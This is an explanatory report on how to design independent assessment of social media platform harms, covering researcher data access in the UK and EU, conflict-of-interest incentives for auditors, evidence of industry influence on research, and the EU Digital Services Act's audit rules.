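# Designing an independent body to assess platform harms: conflict-of-interest rules and the choice of assessor

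## What independent assessors of platform harms do

An independent assessor of platform harms is a person or organisation outside a social media company that analyses the company's data or systems to judge whether its products harm people or whether it has followed a rule. Accounting firms, university research groups, charities and regulators do this work. They depend on platform data, meaning the company's records about its users, content, ranking systems (the software that decides which posts each person sees), experiments and internal research. The company being assessed (the platform) controls those records, so anyone who sets up an assessment body has to decide how outsiders will get access to them and which outsiders to trust.

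### Harms, and the records that reveal them

A platform harm is damage to people's health, safety or rights that a platform's design or content causes or makes worse. One example is compulsive use by teenagers. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a policy paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes teenagers who spend longer on social media than they intend and find it hard to stop. It cites a figure from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that 15- to 17-year-olds spend an average of 6 hours 20 minutes a day online, including time outside social media. It also cites research that associates heavy screen use with shorter and poorer sleep. This association doesn't show how much of the lost sleep the apps cause, since teenagers who already sleep badly may turn to their phones.

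Assessors also examine exposure to self-harm content, meaning posts that show, encourage or explain self-injury. They need to know who saw the posts, how many times, and whether a child went looking for them or the ranking system put them in the feed, because a count of the posts alone is not much use.

Surveys capture little of this. Megan Wood, a researcher with the Born in Bradford health study, wrote that researchers ask children how much time they spend online each day but learn nothing from the answers about what the children see there. Her case study appears in Orben, Dommett and colleagues' *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026), a report by a UK taskforce on data access.

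Researchers can collect data without a platform's cooperation by scraping, which uses software to copy what a web page displays, or by asking users to donate their own records. In *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics described scraping as legally and ethically awkward, and donation as expensive and time-consuming if the sample is to be robust. Scraping can collect a self-harm post but cannot show which children saw it. Neither method gives researchers the results of experiments in which a platform gives a feature to some users, withholds it from others and compares the two groups. Those experiments can provide the best evidence of whether a feature causes harm.

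### Three jobs that people confuse

An "independent audit" of a platform may refer to any of three jobs. A compliance check compares what the platform did with what a rule requires. Verification tests whether a figure the platform has published is accurate. Effect measurement examines how a product or safety feature affects the people who use it.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August 2026 to introduce default time limits for teenagers in the United States under a settlement that was subject to court approval (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online*). The UK government plans an overnight version for 16- and 17-year-olds, who will lose access between midnight and 6am unless they change the setting. In a simplified example, a rule gives every user under 18 a limit of two hours a day, which the user can switch off, and the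 platform reports that 80% of teenagers leave it on.

| Job | Question about the time limit | Data the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance check | Did the platform switch the limit on for every account the rule covers? | Settings on a sample of accounts; the dates of changes; the platform's method for working out age; test accounts that the assessor opens itself |
| Verification | Do 80% of teenagers really leave the limit on? | The account records behind the figure; the definitions of "teenager" and "leave on"; the code that did the counting |
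| Effect measurement | Do teenagers spend less time on the platform, sleep better or feel more in control than they would have without the limit? | Time spent before and after; a comparison group without the limit, ideally one picked at random; sleep and wellbeing data from outside the platform; use of other apps |

The answers can differ. A platform could apply the limit to every account and accurately report that 80% of users leave it on. The limit could still achieve nothing if the 20% who switch it off are the heaviest users, or if everyone else moves to another app after two hours. The 80% figure could also be calculated correctly but still mislead if it leaves out children who gave a false adult birth date.

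The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) is the transcript of a House of Lords evidence session on 3 November. In it the chair, Baroness Keeley, cited an Ofcom report on how children had fared under the Online Safety Act, the UK's 2023 law on online platforms. Ofcom had found that nine months after platforms' duties to protect children took effect, children were encountering harmful material about as much as before. This result is equally compatible with platforms neglecting their duties and with platforms carrying them out but the measures not working. Stricter enforcement would help only in the first case, and a regulator needs a compliance check to find out which case it is facing.

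Platforms' own claims need the same sorting. Social media services told DSIT that many users find settings such as bedtime reminders beneficial. An assessor could verify that users had reported this without learning whether anyone went to bed earlier. The UK government expects its ban on social media for under-16s to take effect in spring 2027. The Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research, will pay for independent studies of the ban's effect on mental health, with tens of thousands of teenagers taking part. The audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of the largest platforms check compliance, so a body that wants to know about effects will have to commission other research.

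### First-, second- and third-party assessment

In first-party assessment, a platform's own staff assess its risks. They know the systems and can see all the data, but their employer decides what the public hears. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords and a long-standing campaigner for children's safety online, complained in her foreword to the taskforce's report that policy had left companies to assess their own risks internally.

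A second-party assessor is an outside firm working under contract to the platform. A third-party assessor has no such contract and does not depend on the platform for income. A regulator or a publicly funded university team would qualify. The term is used differently in quality-management auditing, where a certification firm counts as a third party even when the company it inspects pays it. A platform can therefore announce a "third-party audit" by a firm it hired. Checking who signed the contract is safer than relying on the label.

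An assessor is independent in fact when the platform's interests have no influence on its judgement. It appears independent when an informed outsider who knew its ties would find no reason to doubt that judgement. An assessor can have one kind of independence without the other. A researcher who took travel money from a platform may look compromised even if the money had no effect on their judgement. Another researcher may have no interests to declare but be hoping for a job at the platform. Outsiders cannot inspect motives, so rules have to address the ties that outsiders can see. This is why a conflict of interest is usually defined as a secondary interest that creates a risk of distorting judgement, whether or not it does so.

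Legal definitions of independence can be loose. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines independent research as research carried out "other than on behalf of" a regulated service. A professor with a grant from a platform could meet that definition if the work was not done on the platform's behalf. Yet NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics observed that academics who depend on grants may align their research with the funder's interests, and that the funder may be a platform.

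### Five decisions that any design must settle

A platform can influence an assessment at several points, so whoever designs the assessment has to decide who picks the assessor, who pays, who sets the questions, who supplies the data and who may publish. The platform will often make any decision the designer leaves open, because it already has the data and usually the money.

Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025), a report to Parliament, sets out several models that divide these decisions differently. Under direct access, the law would require platforms to share data, but the platforms would accredit the researchers and handle appeals themselves. The platform would therefore pick the assessor. It would also largely determine the questions, since researchers would have no say in which data they got, when, or in what form.

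In Ofcom's "notice to service" model, an intermediary body between platforms and researchers vets applications and mediates disputes. Researchers would propose projects and request particular datasets, which the platform would still host and provide. In the repository model, the intermediary would give researchers access itself and might also host the data. This leaves the platform with the least control, but it is expensive. Ofcom was also unsure whether any existing authority had the skills to run an intermediary.

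A repository contains only the data that the platform supplies. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics argued that researchers need some assurance that the data are accurate and complete, and that whoever runs a sharing scheme should have a way to audit the data. Even an independent assessor will misjudge compulsive use if the data leave out the heaviest users.

The 2025 Act lets ministers charge fees to both applicants and platforms, so a platform could help fund the system without choosing where its money goes. The Act also lists examples of what the rules on researcher access may cover, including applications, safeguards, enforcement and appeals. The right to publish is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, so ministers might still include it in the rules. Including it would be worthwhile, because a platform that can veto or delay a report can suppress an unwelcome finding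 even if someone else chose and paid the assessor.

### Access to data in late 2026

Researchers have lost much of the access to platform data they had before 2023. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API (application programming interface, a way for one program to request data from another) in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that X's cheapest package cost $42,000 a month for 50 million tweets, and warned that platforms sometimes withdraw tools with little notice.

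The *Social Media Data Transparency Index*, by NetLab UFRJ and the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy, rates 15 platforms in the European Union, the UK and Brazil on how open their public data are. Only YouTube and Bluesky reached the top band for user posts. Facebook and Instagram offer public posts only through the Meta Content Library, a controlled environment from which researchers cannot export individual records, and Meta's score for user posts was "Negligible" in all three regions. Because the index measures openness, platforms lose points even for restrictions that may be sensible for sensitive material. The index also leaves out non-public data, which approved "vetted researchers" can request in the European Union under the DSA. Law made less difference than the research teams expected. The European Union did best on advertising data, but platforms there still had wide discretion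 over how to carry out their obligations.

Much of the testimony about shrinking access comes from researchers, who have an interest in getting more access. Ofcom also consulted platforms, including Meta and Reddit. It too found that researchers faced increasing barriers and a growing gap between what platforms know and what outsiders can learn.

The UK government has been slow to use its legal power to make platforms share data with researchers. DSIT acknowledged in an October 2024 impact assessment that platforms had no obligation to do so. The 2025 Act then inserted section 154A into the Online Safety Act. This section lets ministers require platforms to provide information for independent research into online safety. It has been fully in force since 20 August 2025, but platforms have no duties under it until ministers make regulations. Ministers must consult first, and both Houses of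 Parliament must approve the first set of regulations. On 30 March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the Lords in a written answer that the government had not yet published a consultation (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). Orben and colleagues were still waiting for an implementation plan in June.

The taskforce published its final report on 9 September. According to Smart Data Research UK's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026), the report recommends clearer legal guidance on scraping, a standard process for data donation and, most significantly, a statutory intermediary. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, wrote that the intermediary would take time because its governance, funding and technical design were still undecided.

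Regulators have stronger powers than researchers, and platforms have fought those too. In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X formal notices demanding figures on how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had encountered harmful content. All three challenged the notices in court. X called its notice "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator" and put the cost in the millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). The High Court rejected the argument that the requests were disproportionate and dismissed the case on 30 October. In *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*, Hudson (2026) described the case as the first legal test of Ofcom's new power to demand data. Meta said it was disappointed, and TikTok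 said it was considering the judgment.

The ruling helps Ofcom more than it helps anyone else. As Orben and colleagues pointed out, Parliament gave the regulator these powers for oversight and enforcement, not to give independent researchers systematic access. The notices also asked for totals that the companies will calculate, and an assessor would need the underlying records to verify them.

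## How a financial stake changes what assessors find

An assessor with full access to a platform's records can still produce a misleading report if it has a financial stake, meaning it gains or loses money depending on what it finds. This can happen without anyone making up data. The assessor may go easy on a client it hopes to keep, or the study's design may favour one answer. The platform may also pick assessors who already share its view, or publish only the results it likes.

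### The hope of repeat business

Suppose a platform hires a firm to audit it every year, and the firm finds a serious problem that it could describe as minor. A mild report makes the platform more likely to hire the firm again. But someone may later discover what the firm played down, and it could then face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of other clients. If the firm cares only about money, leniency pays when:

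(chance of reappointment after a clean report − chance after a critical one) × value of future work > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

In an invented example, a platform reappoints the firm that assesses it 90% of the time after a clean report and 60% of the time after a critical one. Reappointment is worth €5 million to the firm. There is a 5% chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and exposure would cost the firm €10 million.

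| Arrangement | Expected gain from leniency | Expected cost of leniency | Net result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reappointment depends on the result; 5% chance of exposure | (0.9 − 0.6) × €5m = €1.5m | 0.05 × €10m = €0.5m | Gains €1m |
| Reappointment does not depend on the result; 5% chance of exposure | 0 × €5m = €0 | 0.05 × €10m = €0.5m | Loses €0.5m |
| Reappointment depends on the result; 20% chance of exposure | (0.9 − 0.6) × €5m = €1.5m | 0.2 × €10m = €2m | Loses €0.5m |

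Either change is enough to make honesty more profitable than leniency. With these numbers, that happens once the chance of exposure exceeds 15%, or once the gap between the two reappointment rates falls below 10 percentage points. A heavier penalty could also work, but at a 5% chance of exposure it would have to exceed €30 million, and a small firm would close down before losing that much.

Making reappointment independent of an assessor's findings is safer than trying to make exposure more likely, because it works even if nobody knows how likely exposure is. Exposure requires someone else to repeat the work, and few people outside a platform have the records to do that. Researchers tried both changes together on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

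The same calculation applies to a professor who hopes for another grant, or to a charity that wants a sponsor to renew. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that plaintiffs in US court filings claimed TikTok had sponsored the National PTA, a parent-teacher association, and that TikTok officials said afterwards that the PTA would "do whatever we want going forward in the fall". Even if this account is accurate, it shows what TikTok staff expected for their money, but not what the PTA did.

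### Choosing people who already agree

A platform can get lenient reports without changing anyone's behaviour. If 100 firms that are lenient by temperament and 100 that are strict had the reappointment rates from the example above, about 73 of the lenient firms and 22 of the strict ones would still have work after three rounds. More than three quarters of the remaining firms would be lenient, although no firm would have altered a finding to please a client.

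*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process among scientists and calls it "industrial selection". A company looks at a varied pool of researchers, funds those whose methods and interests suit it, and does not interfere with their work. The money helps them publish more, which helps them win promotion, and their approach becomes more prominent in the field. In one case from heart medicine, drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to find drugs for irregular heartbeats safe and effective, and many of those scientists became leading figures.

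Companies can select topics in this way too. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. That research may be sound, but it draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a parallel in the studies of "nudges" that Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted, most of which tested labels meant to discourage users from sharing bad content. These studies focus on correcting users' behaviour and give a regulator little information about the ranking system.

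Industrial selection is hard to address with conflict-of-interest rules because each researcher can truthfully say that the money never changed their mind. Requiring researchers to declare their funding reveals the tie but does not undo the selection, so someone other than the platform has to choose the researchers.

### Design bias

In every study, researchers choose whom to study, what to measure, how long to continue, and how strong the evidence must be before they report an effect. Design bias means making those choices in a way that favors a wanted result. A study can have this bias even if the researchers follow its design honestly and describe it in full.

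One such choice is how long an experiment lasts. Many experiments ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks, since it is hard to find anyone who has never used one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that these experiments tend to understate harm. Depression that built up over years may not lift in a few weeks, and someone who quits still lives among people who use the platform. They compare that person to a non-smoker who works among smokers.

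A financial stake can also affect the standard of proof. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if a result at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect (p < 0.05). According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's internal research on how its products benefit well-being used a looser threshold of 10%. A joint project by Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election was stricter, and corrected for the many outcomes it tested to guard against flukes. One of its studies found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the researchers reported no significant effect, although the result would still have passed the 10% threshold. The correction was reasonable, but if studies of benefits use a looser threshold than studies of possible damage,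 the published record will lean towards benefits. Whoever commissions an assessment can prevent this by setting one threshold for both in advance.

Assessors can also start measuring at a convenient moment. When Twitter studied whether user-written notes reduced the spread of misleading posts, it counted only the sharing that happened after a note appeared. The notes clearly reduced that later sharing, but most sharing had already happened by then, so the effect on total sharing would have looked much smaller.

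The terms on which a platform supplies data can introduce the same bias. In a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, four research teams will receive data on teenage users but may not ask which posts those teenagers saw, shared or reacted to. Meta's own researchers had studied what teenagers saw and found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of those with body-image problems, against 3.3% for other teenagers. The four teams could not detect this difference, however good their work. Many data agreements also require researchers to delete anything the platform later removes, which takes some of the worst posts out of the sample.

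### Selective publication

Accurate studies can mislead if someone chooses which ones to release. At the usual 5% threshold, a platform that tests a useless safety feature 20 times should expect about one significant result by chance. If that result is favourable and the platform publishes only that one, readers will think the feature works.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect something like this behind a paper in which Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. Facebook banned them during a surge in hate speech around protests in 2020, and hate speech then fell across all platforms, so some of the fall on Facebook might have happened without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed. They infer that Facebook had tried other measures first, which is plausible, but only the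 company's internal records could confirm it.

US school districts allege in court filings that Meta withheld a result from Project Mercury, a 2020 study it ran with the research company Nielsen on the effects of deactivating Facebook. *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that draws on a Reuters report, says people who stopped for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The districts claim that Meta then halted the research. Meta replied that it had stopped a flawed pilot, according to *Unredacted Filings Allege Meta Shelved Study Showing Mental Health Gains*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The objection has some merit, since people who quit an app know they have quit and may report feeling better because they expect to. Publishing the pilot with its flaws explained would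 have let outsiders judge the result for themselves.

Scientists often guard against selective publication with preregistration, publicly posting their hypotheses and planned analyses before the work begins. This offers less protection when a platform controls the data. The 2020 election project preregistered its studies, yet one of them disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. While that study was running, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced such content. The journal's reviewers did not know about these measures, which came to light later. A platform can also analyse its own data first and propose a joint study only if it likes the results. An assessor therefore needs a record of what the platform has already analysed and of any product changes during the study.

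### Meta's lawyers and the long-term youth study

Written evidence that a company tried to steer a study's design is rare, but some entered the public court record on 23 October 2026, in a US lawsuit over harm to young users. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported that the unredacted documents showed Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

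O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, quotes several of the messages. Meta researchers running the Youth Social Emotional Trends Study with the University of Chicago complained that the legal department was trying to block or redesign it. They understood that the lawyers would not approve any longitudinal study, meaning one that follows the same people over time, and asked whether they could run one that wasn't specifically about Facebook or Instagram use. They also asked, "If the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?"

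Each of those changes would have made harm harder to find. A survey limited to good outcomes cannot record bad ones, and a short study will miss slow changes in mental health. The quoted messages come from the researchers, though, so they show what the researchers thought the lawyers wanted. O'Connor, a philosopher of science who co-wrote the 2025 paper on industry influence, concludes that the lawyers feared what the study would find.

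Testimony from a former Meta researcher supports that reading. In written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Sattizahn (2025) described lawyers reviewing research on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, at every stage from development to the sharing of findings. Lawyers often told Sattizahn that a study or method could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. A company is easier to sue if it knows about a harm, so its lawyers have a reason to block research that might reveal one. An outside assessor who relies on a platform's internal research will have the same gaps in evidence.

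In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the documents also show Meta staff planning to work with the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government, on social media and young people's mental health. Staff hoped to "get credit" for proposing the work and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". If that failed, they would turn to another group and make sure that it did not evaluate product features. O'Connor does not report that the National Academies went along with any of this. Even so, the plan shows why a respected assessor needs to control its own questions. Meta staff expected to benefit from the institution's reputation without having to influence its answers.

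Meta had copied lawyers into many of the messages to keep them confidential as legal advice, but by O'Connor's account, the judge rejected this tactic. In a separate case in July 2026, Washington DC's highest court left in place orders that Meta disclose communications about its research on young users' well-being, as Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reported.

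Meta had made its case for secrecy before the October documents appeared. In August a senior data analyst at the company told a Tennessee jury that Meta should not release its user research, arguing that an earlier leak had shown it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). When four Meta employees accused the company in 2025 of deleting evidence of harm to children, it replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Both concerns are legitimate, but they don't explain why a study should ask only about positive outcomes.

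### How common ties are in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examines how common ties to platforms are in social media research. The researchers collected 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched for links between each author and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A link could be funding, employment, or a past collaboration with company employees. They found these links in OpenAlex, a public database of scientific publications, and in the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked the funding and employment links by hand against other sources.

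A paper counted as tied if at least one author had a link recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure. The disclosure period was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

| Group | Number examined | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Papers (at least one author with a tie) | 295 | 49% |
| Authors | 1,210 | 21% |
| Academic editors | 80 | 34% |
| Peer reviewers whose names the journals published | 82 | 30% |

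Only 20% of the papers revealed a tie anywhere in their text, so readers could not see most of the ties. The team found a tie in 42% of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests. Disclosure had not clearly improved over time. None of the editors' or reviewers' ties appeared in the published papers, although reviewers may have told editors about theirs privately.

Half of the papers can have ties when only a fifth of authors do, because a paper needs only one tied author to count. The ties are also concentrated among a small share of authors. For each author, the team added up the years in which they had received funding from, or worked with, each company. The average was 1.27 years and the highest was 33. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have a tie, and almost all of those with six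 or more did.

This concentration affects who judges new research, since journals choose editors and reviewers from among prominent scientists. Editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. Of those papers, 11% came from the editor's own current or recent co-authors. Journals normally forbid this, and the team found no cases among editors without ties. The team estimated that about 80% of all the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers, but this figure is the least certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

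The team also sorted the papers by topic. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests how individuals respond to false headlines. They were scarce in research on platform dynamics, the topic most likely to expose problems in the product. In mental health research, the share with ties was about average. This is mildly reassuring for someone assessing harm to teenagers, though it doesn't measure whether ties affected what those papers concluded.

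A tie does not prove bias, and the study did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to platforms. It also cannot show whether companies seek out scientists who are already prominent or make them prominent by supporting them. Similarly, the pattern in topics could mean that money changed researchers' interests, or that companies backed people who already had those interests. Papers with ties received roughly twice as much attention in citations, news and policy documents, but better data could explain this just as well as publicity.

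The definition of a tie is also broad, so someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as tied when writing about Facebook. But the study misses some ties, because it left out TikTok and Snapchat and had no data on gifts, shares or consulting work that never became public. When the team compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A database search will miss most of the funding, so a body that checks applicants for conflicts should ask for full CVs and signed declarations.

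Bak-Coleman and colleagues declared ties of their own. West was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received none of the money, and two of the authors belong to a research centre that Microsoft has funded.

### The evidence from drug and device trials

Medical researchers have measured whether sponsored research reaches different results, which the social media study could not do. Most trial reports name their funder and many trials measure similar things, so researchers can sort trials by sponsor and compare them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had compared drug and medical device trials in this way. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

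Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies favoured the product on each measure, about 64% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67% would reach favourable conclusions. Sponsored studies were also only 0.83 times as likely to reach conclusions that matched their results.

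Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who is receiving the treatment). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers thought sponsors might bias a study, including how they frame questions, which results they report, and "spin" in the conclusions. An oversight body that checks only whether an assessor followed its method would probably miss these.

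Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence "definitive", but the review graded it as only moderate quality for the results on whether products worked and low quality for the conclusions. On harms, which matter most for platforms, the review had only four papers and very low-quality evidence. The ratio there was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have made a large difference in either direction or none. Companies may also choose to fund trials of products they have good reason to think will work, which would produce favourable results without any bias in the trial.

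Later evidence supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are probably more successful than average, and the comparison does not include trials without industry funding.

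Animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, are an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that research without industry money found larger benefits than sponsored research did. Yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 sponsored studies, against 21 of 28 others. These numbers are small, and the difference in conclusions could be due to chance. Still, a reader of any sponsored assessment should compare the summary with the results tables.

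Researchers cannot simply apply the 1.27 figure to social media, because platform studies measure many different outcomes. As long as most financial ties stay hidden, they also cannot reliably separate sponsored from independent work to compare them. The medical evidence still makes it unsafe to assume that skilled and honest researchers are immune to the influence of a financial stake.

### What ties can add, and other motives

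Some research needs a platform's help. The 2020 election project changed what real users saw on Facebook and Instagram, which outsiders could not have done alone. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) reported that Meta shared user data and provided $20 million but did not pay the academics directly, and that the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago coordinated the work. People who have worked inside a platform also know what its data fields mean and which records exist. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves reject a complete separation between industry and universities, because collaboration gives academics data and helps companies apply the findings.

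In return, Meta kept the right to approve every experimental design, and the lead academics could choose only colleagues who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Not paying the researchers dealt with one kind of stake, but they still depended on Meta for access. Under a better arrangement, a platform's staff would explain the data but have no say over questions, designs or publication.

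A ban on anyone who has ever had a tie would exclude nearly all of the authors who publish most often in the leading journals. About four in five authors in the 2026 study had no tie that the team could find, so there would still be people to appoint, but on average they will be less prominent and have less experience with platform data.

Assessors with no tie to a platform aren't necessarily neutral. O'Connor points out that scientists also skew their study designs towards their social commitments, or towards a striking result that a journal will publish. Critics of her team's work, many of them academics who take money from or work with tech companies, have called it polemical and the comparison with tobacco unfair. Those ties don't make the criticism wrong. The 2025 paper urges journals to value observational studies more highly, partly because these studies regularly find harm. A researcher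 who picks a method for that reason also risks design bias.

Suspicion of a platform's influence can itself do damage. The documents released in October included notes of a meeting at which Meta staff discussed how to turn academics against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for harm to teenagers' mental health. Auerbach (2026) points out in *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach* that the staff came from a research team and were not Meta's top executives. One of them hoped to get the statistician Andrew Gelman to write a critical article, but Gelman said Meta had never contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticised Haidt's book, had to deny publicly that Meta had ever approached her to shape what she said. In *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, Heer (2026) found nothing in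 the notes that referred to her directly. If a platform's plans are enough to discredit people who never took part in them, honest critics will have good reason to avoid the subject. Conflict rules should therefore apply to documented ties, regardless of whose argument a finding helps.

Pressure can also come from public officials. The technology researcher danah boyd oversaw the research for a US task force on children's internet safety while a graduate student. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026), boyd recalls giving the report to Richard Blumenthal, then an attorney general, who disliked the findings and told boyd to find different data. Supporters of Blumenthal's Senate campaign later tried to show that boyd had falsified data for the tech industry. A television reporter spent weeks investigating, found that boyd had reported the research accurately, and dropped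 the story.

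## Deciding whether paid commercial auditors are enough

The designers of an assessment body could let platforms keep hiring their own auditors and rely on independence rules to protect the auditors' judgement. The European Union does this under the Digital Services Act, which limits which firms a platform may hire for its yearly audit but lets the platform choose and pay the firm. Platforms published two rounds of these audits, in late 2024 and late 2025, which give a good indication of how reliable formal rules can make paid audits.

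### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit* reproduces in full, requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These services each have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor judges whether the company met its duties under Chapter III of the DSA and kept any commitments it made under EU codes of conduct and crisis protocols.

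Some of these duties are narrow, such as confirming receipt when someone reports illegal content. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader. They require a company to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, which include harm to minors and to public health.

The auditor must be independent of the platform and of any company connected to it. Article 37 sets these specific conditions:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit to selling none in the 12 months after it.
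- The auditor must not have carried out these audits for the platform for more than 10 consecutive years.
- The auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

The firm also needs expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics.

These conditions leave much of the financial stake in place. The 12-month bars apply only to related services. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed audit rules, makes clear that a firm can qualify even if it also audits the platform's accounts. Under the 10-year limit, a firm in its first year can still hope for nine more audits. The ban on result-dependent fees covers the current fee but not the chance of reappointment, which made leniency profitable in the earlier calculation. Article 37 does not stop a platform from dropping an auditor after one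 critical report.

The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions and avoid influencing its work. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to say what it will do, and may refuse a recommendation if it explains why. It must publish the audit report within three months, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex.

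### What the delegated regulation adds

Under the European Commission's regulation, the platform itself checks that a firm meets the independence conditions before hiring it. The platform should look for past work such as advice on internal controls, staff training, software development, content moderation or one-off compliance tests. It must attach its contract with the auditor to the audit report, so outsiders can read the terms. Neither Article 37 nor the regulation requires a regulator to approve the choice.

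The rules on access are strong. Auditors can see personal data, internal documents and IT systems, use the platform's test environments, and interview its staff. The platform may not steer their choice of methods or samples.

However, the platform helps set the standard it must meet. It gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. Auditors must test the platform's internal controls, which are its own procedures for making sure it complies. They only have to test whether the platform meets a duty if they have reasonable doubts or think a test is necessary. Otherwise they can rely on analysing information such as records and logs.

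For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence.

For systemic risks, the regulation requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's safety measures are effective, partly by comparing how the platform handled the risks before and after introducing the measures. This adds some measurement of effects to a compliance check, but a before-and-after comparison without a control group is weak evidence that a measure worked.

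### The results for 2024 and 2025

Nineteen services published audits in the first cycle. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, conducted 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, a post for the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* pointed out that many of the accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms.

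The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in how they look.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| "Positive with comments" conclusions | 17% | 15% |
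| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

Wikipedia's audit report was the only one from 2024 without a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In 2025 the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points.

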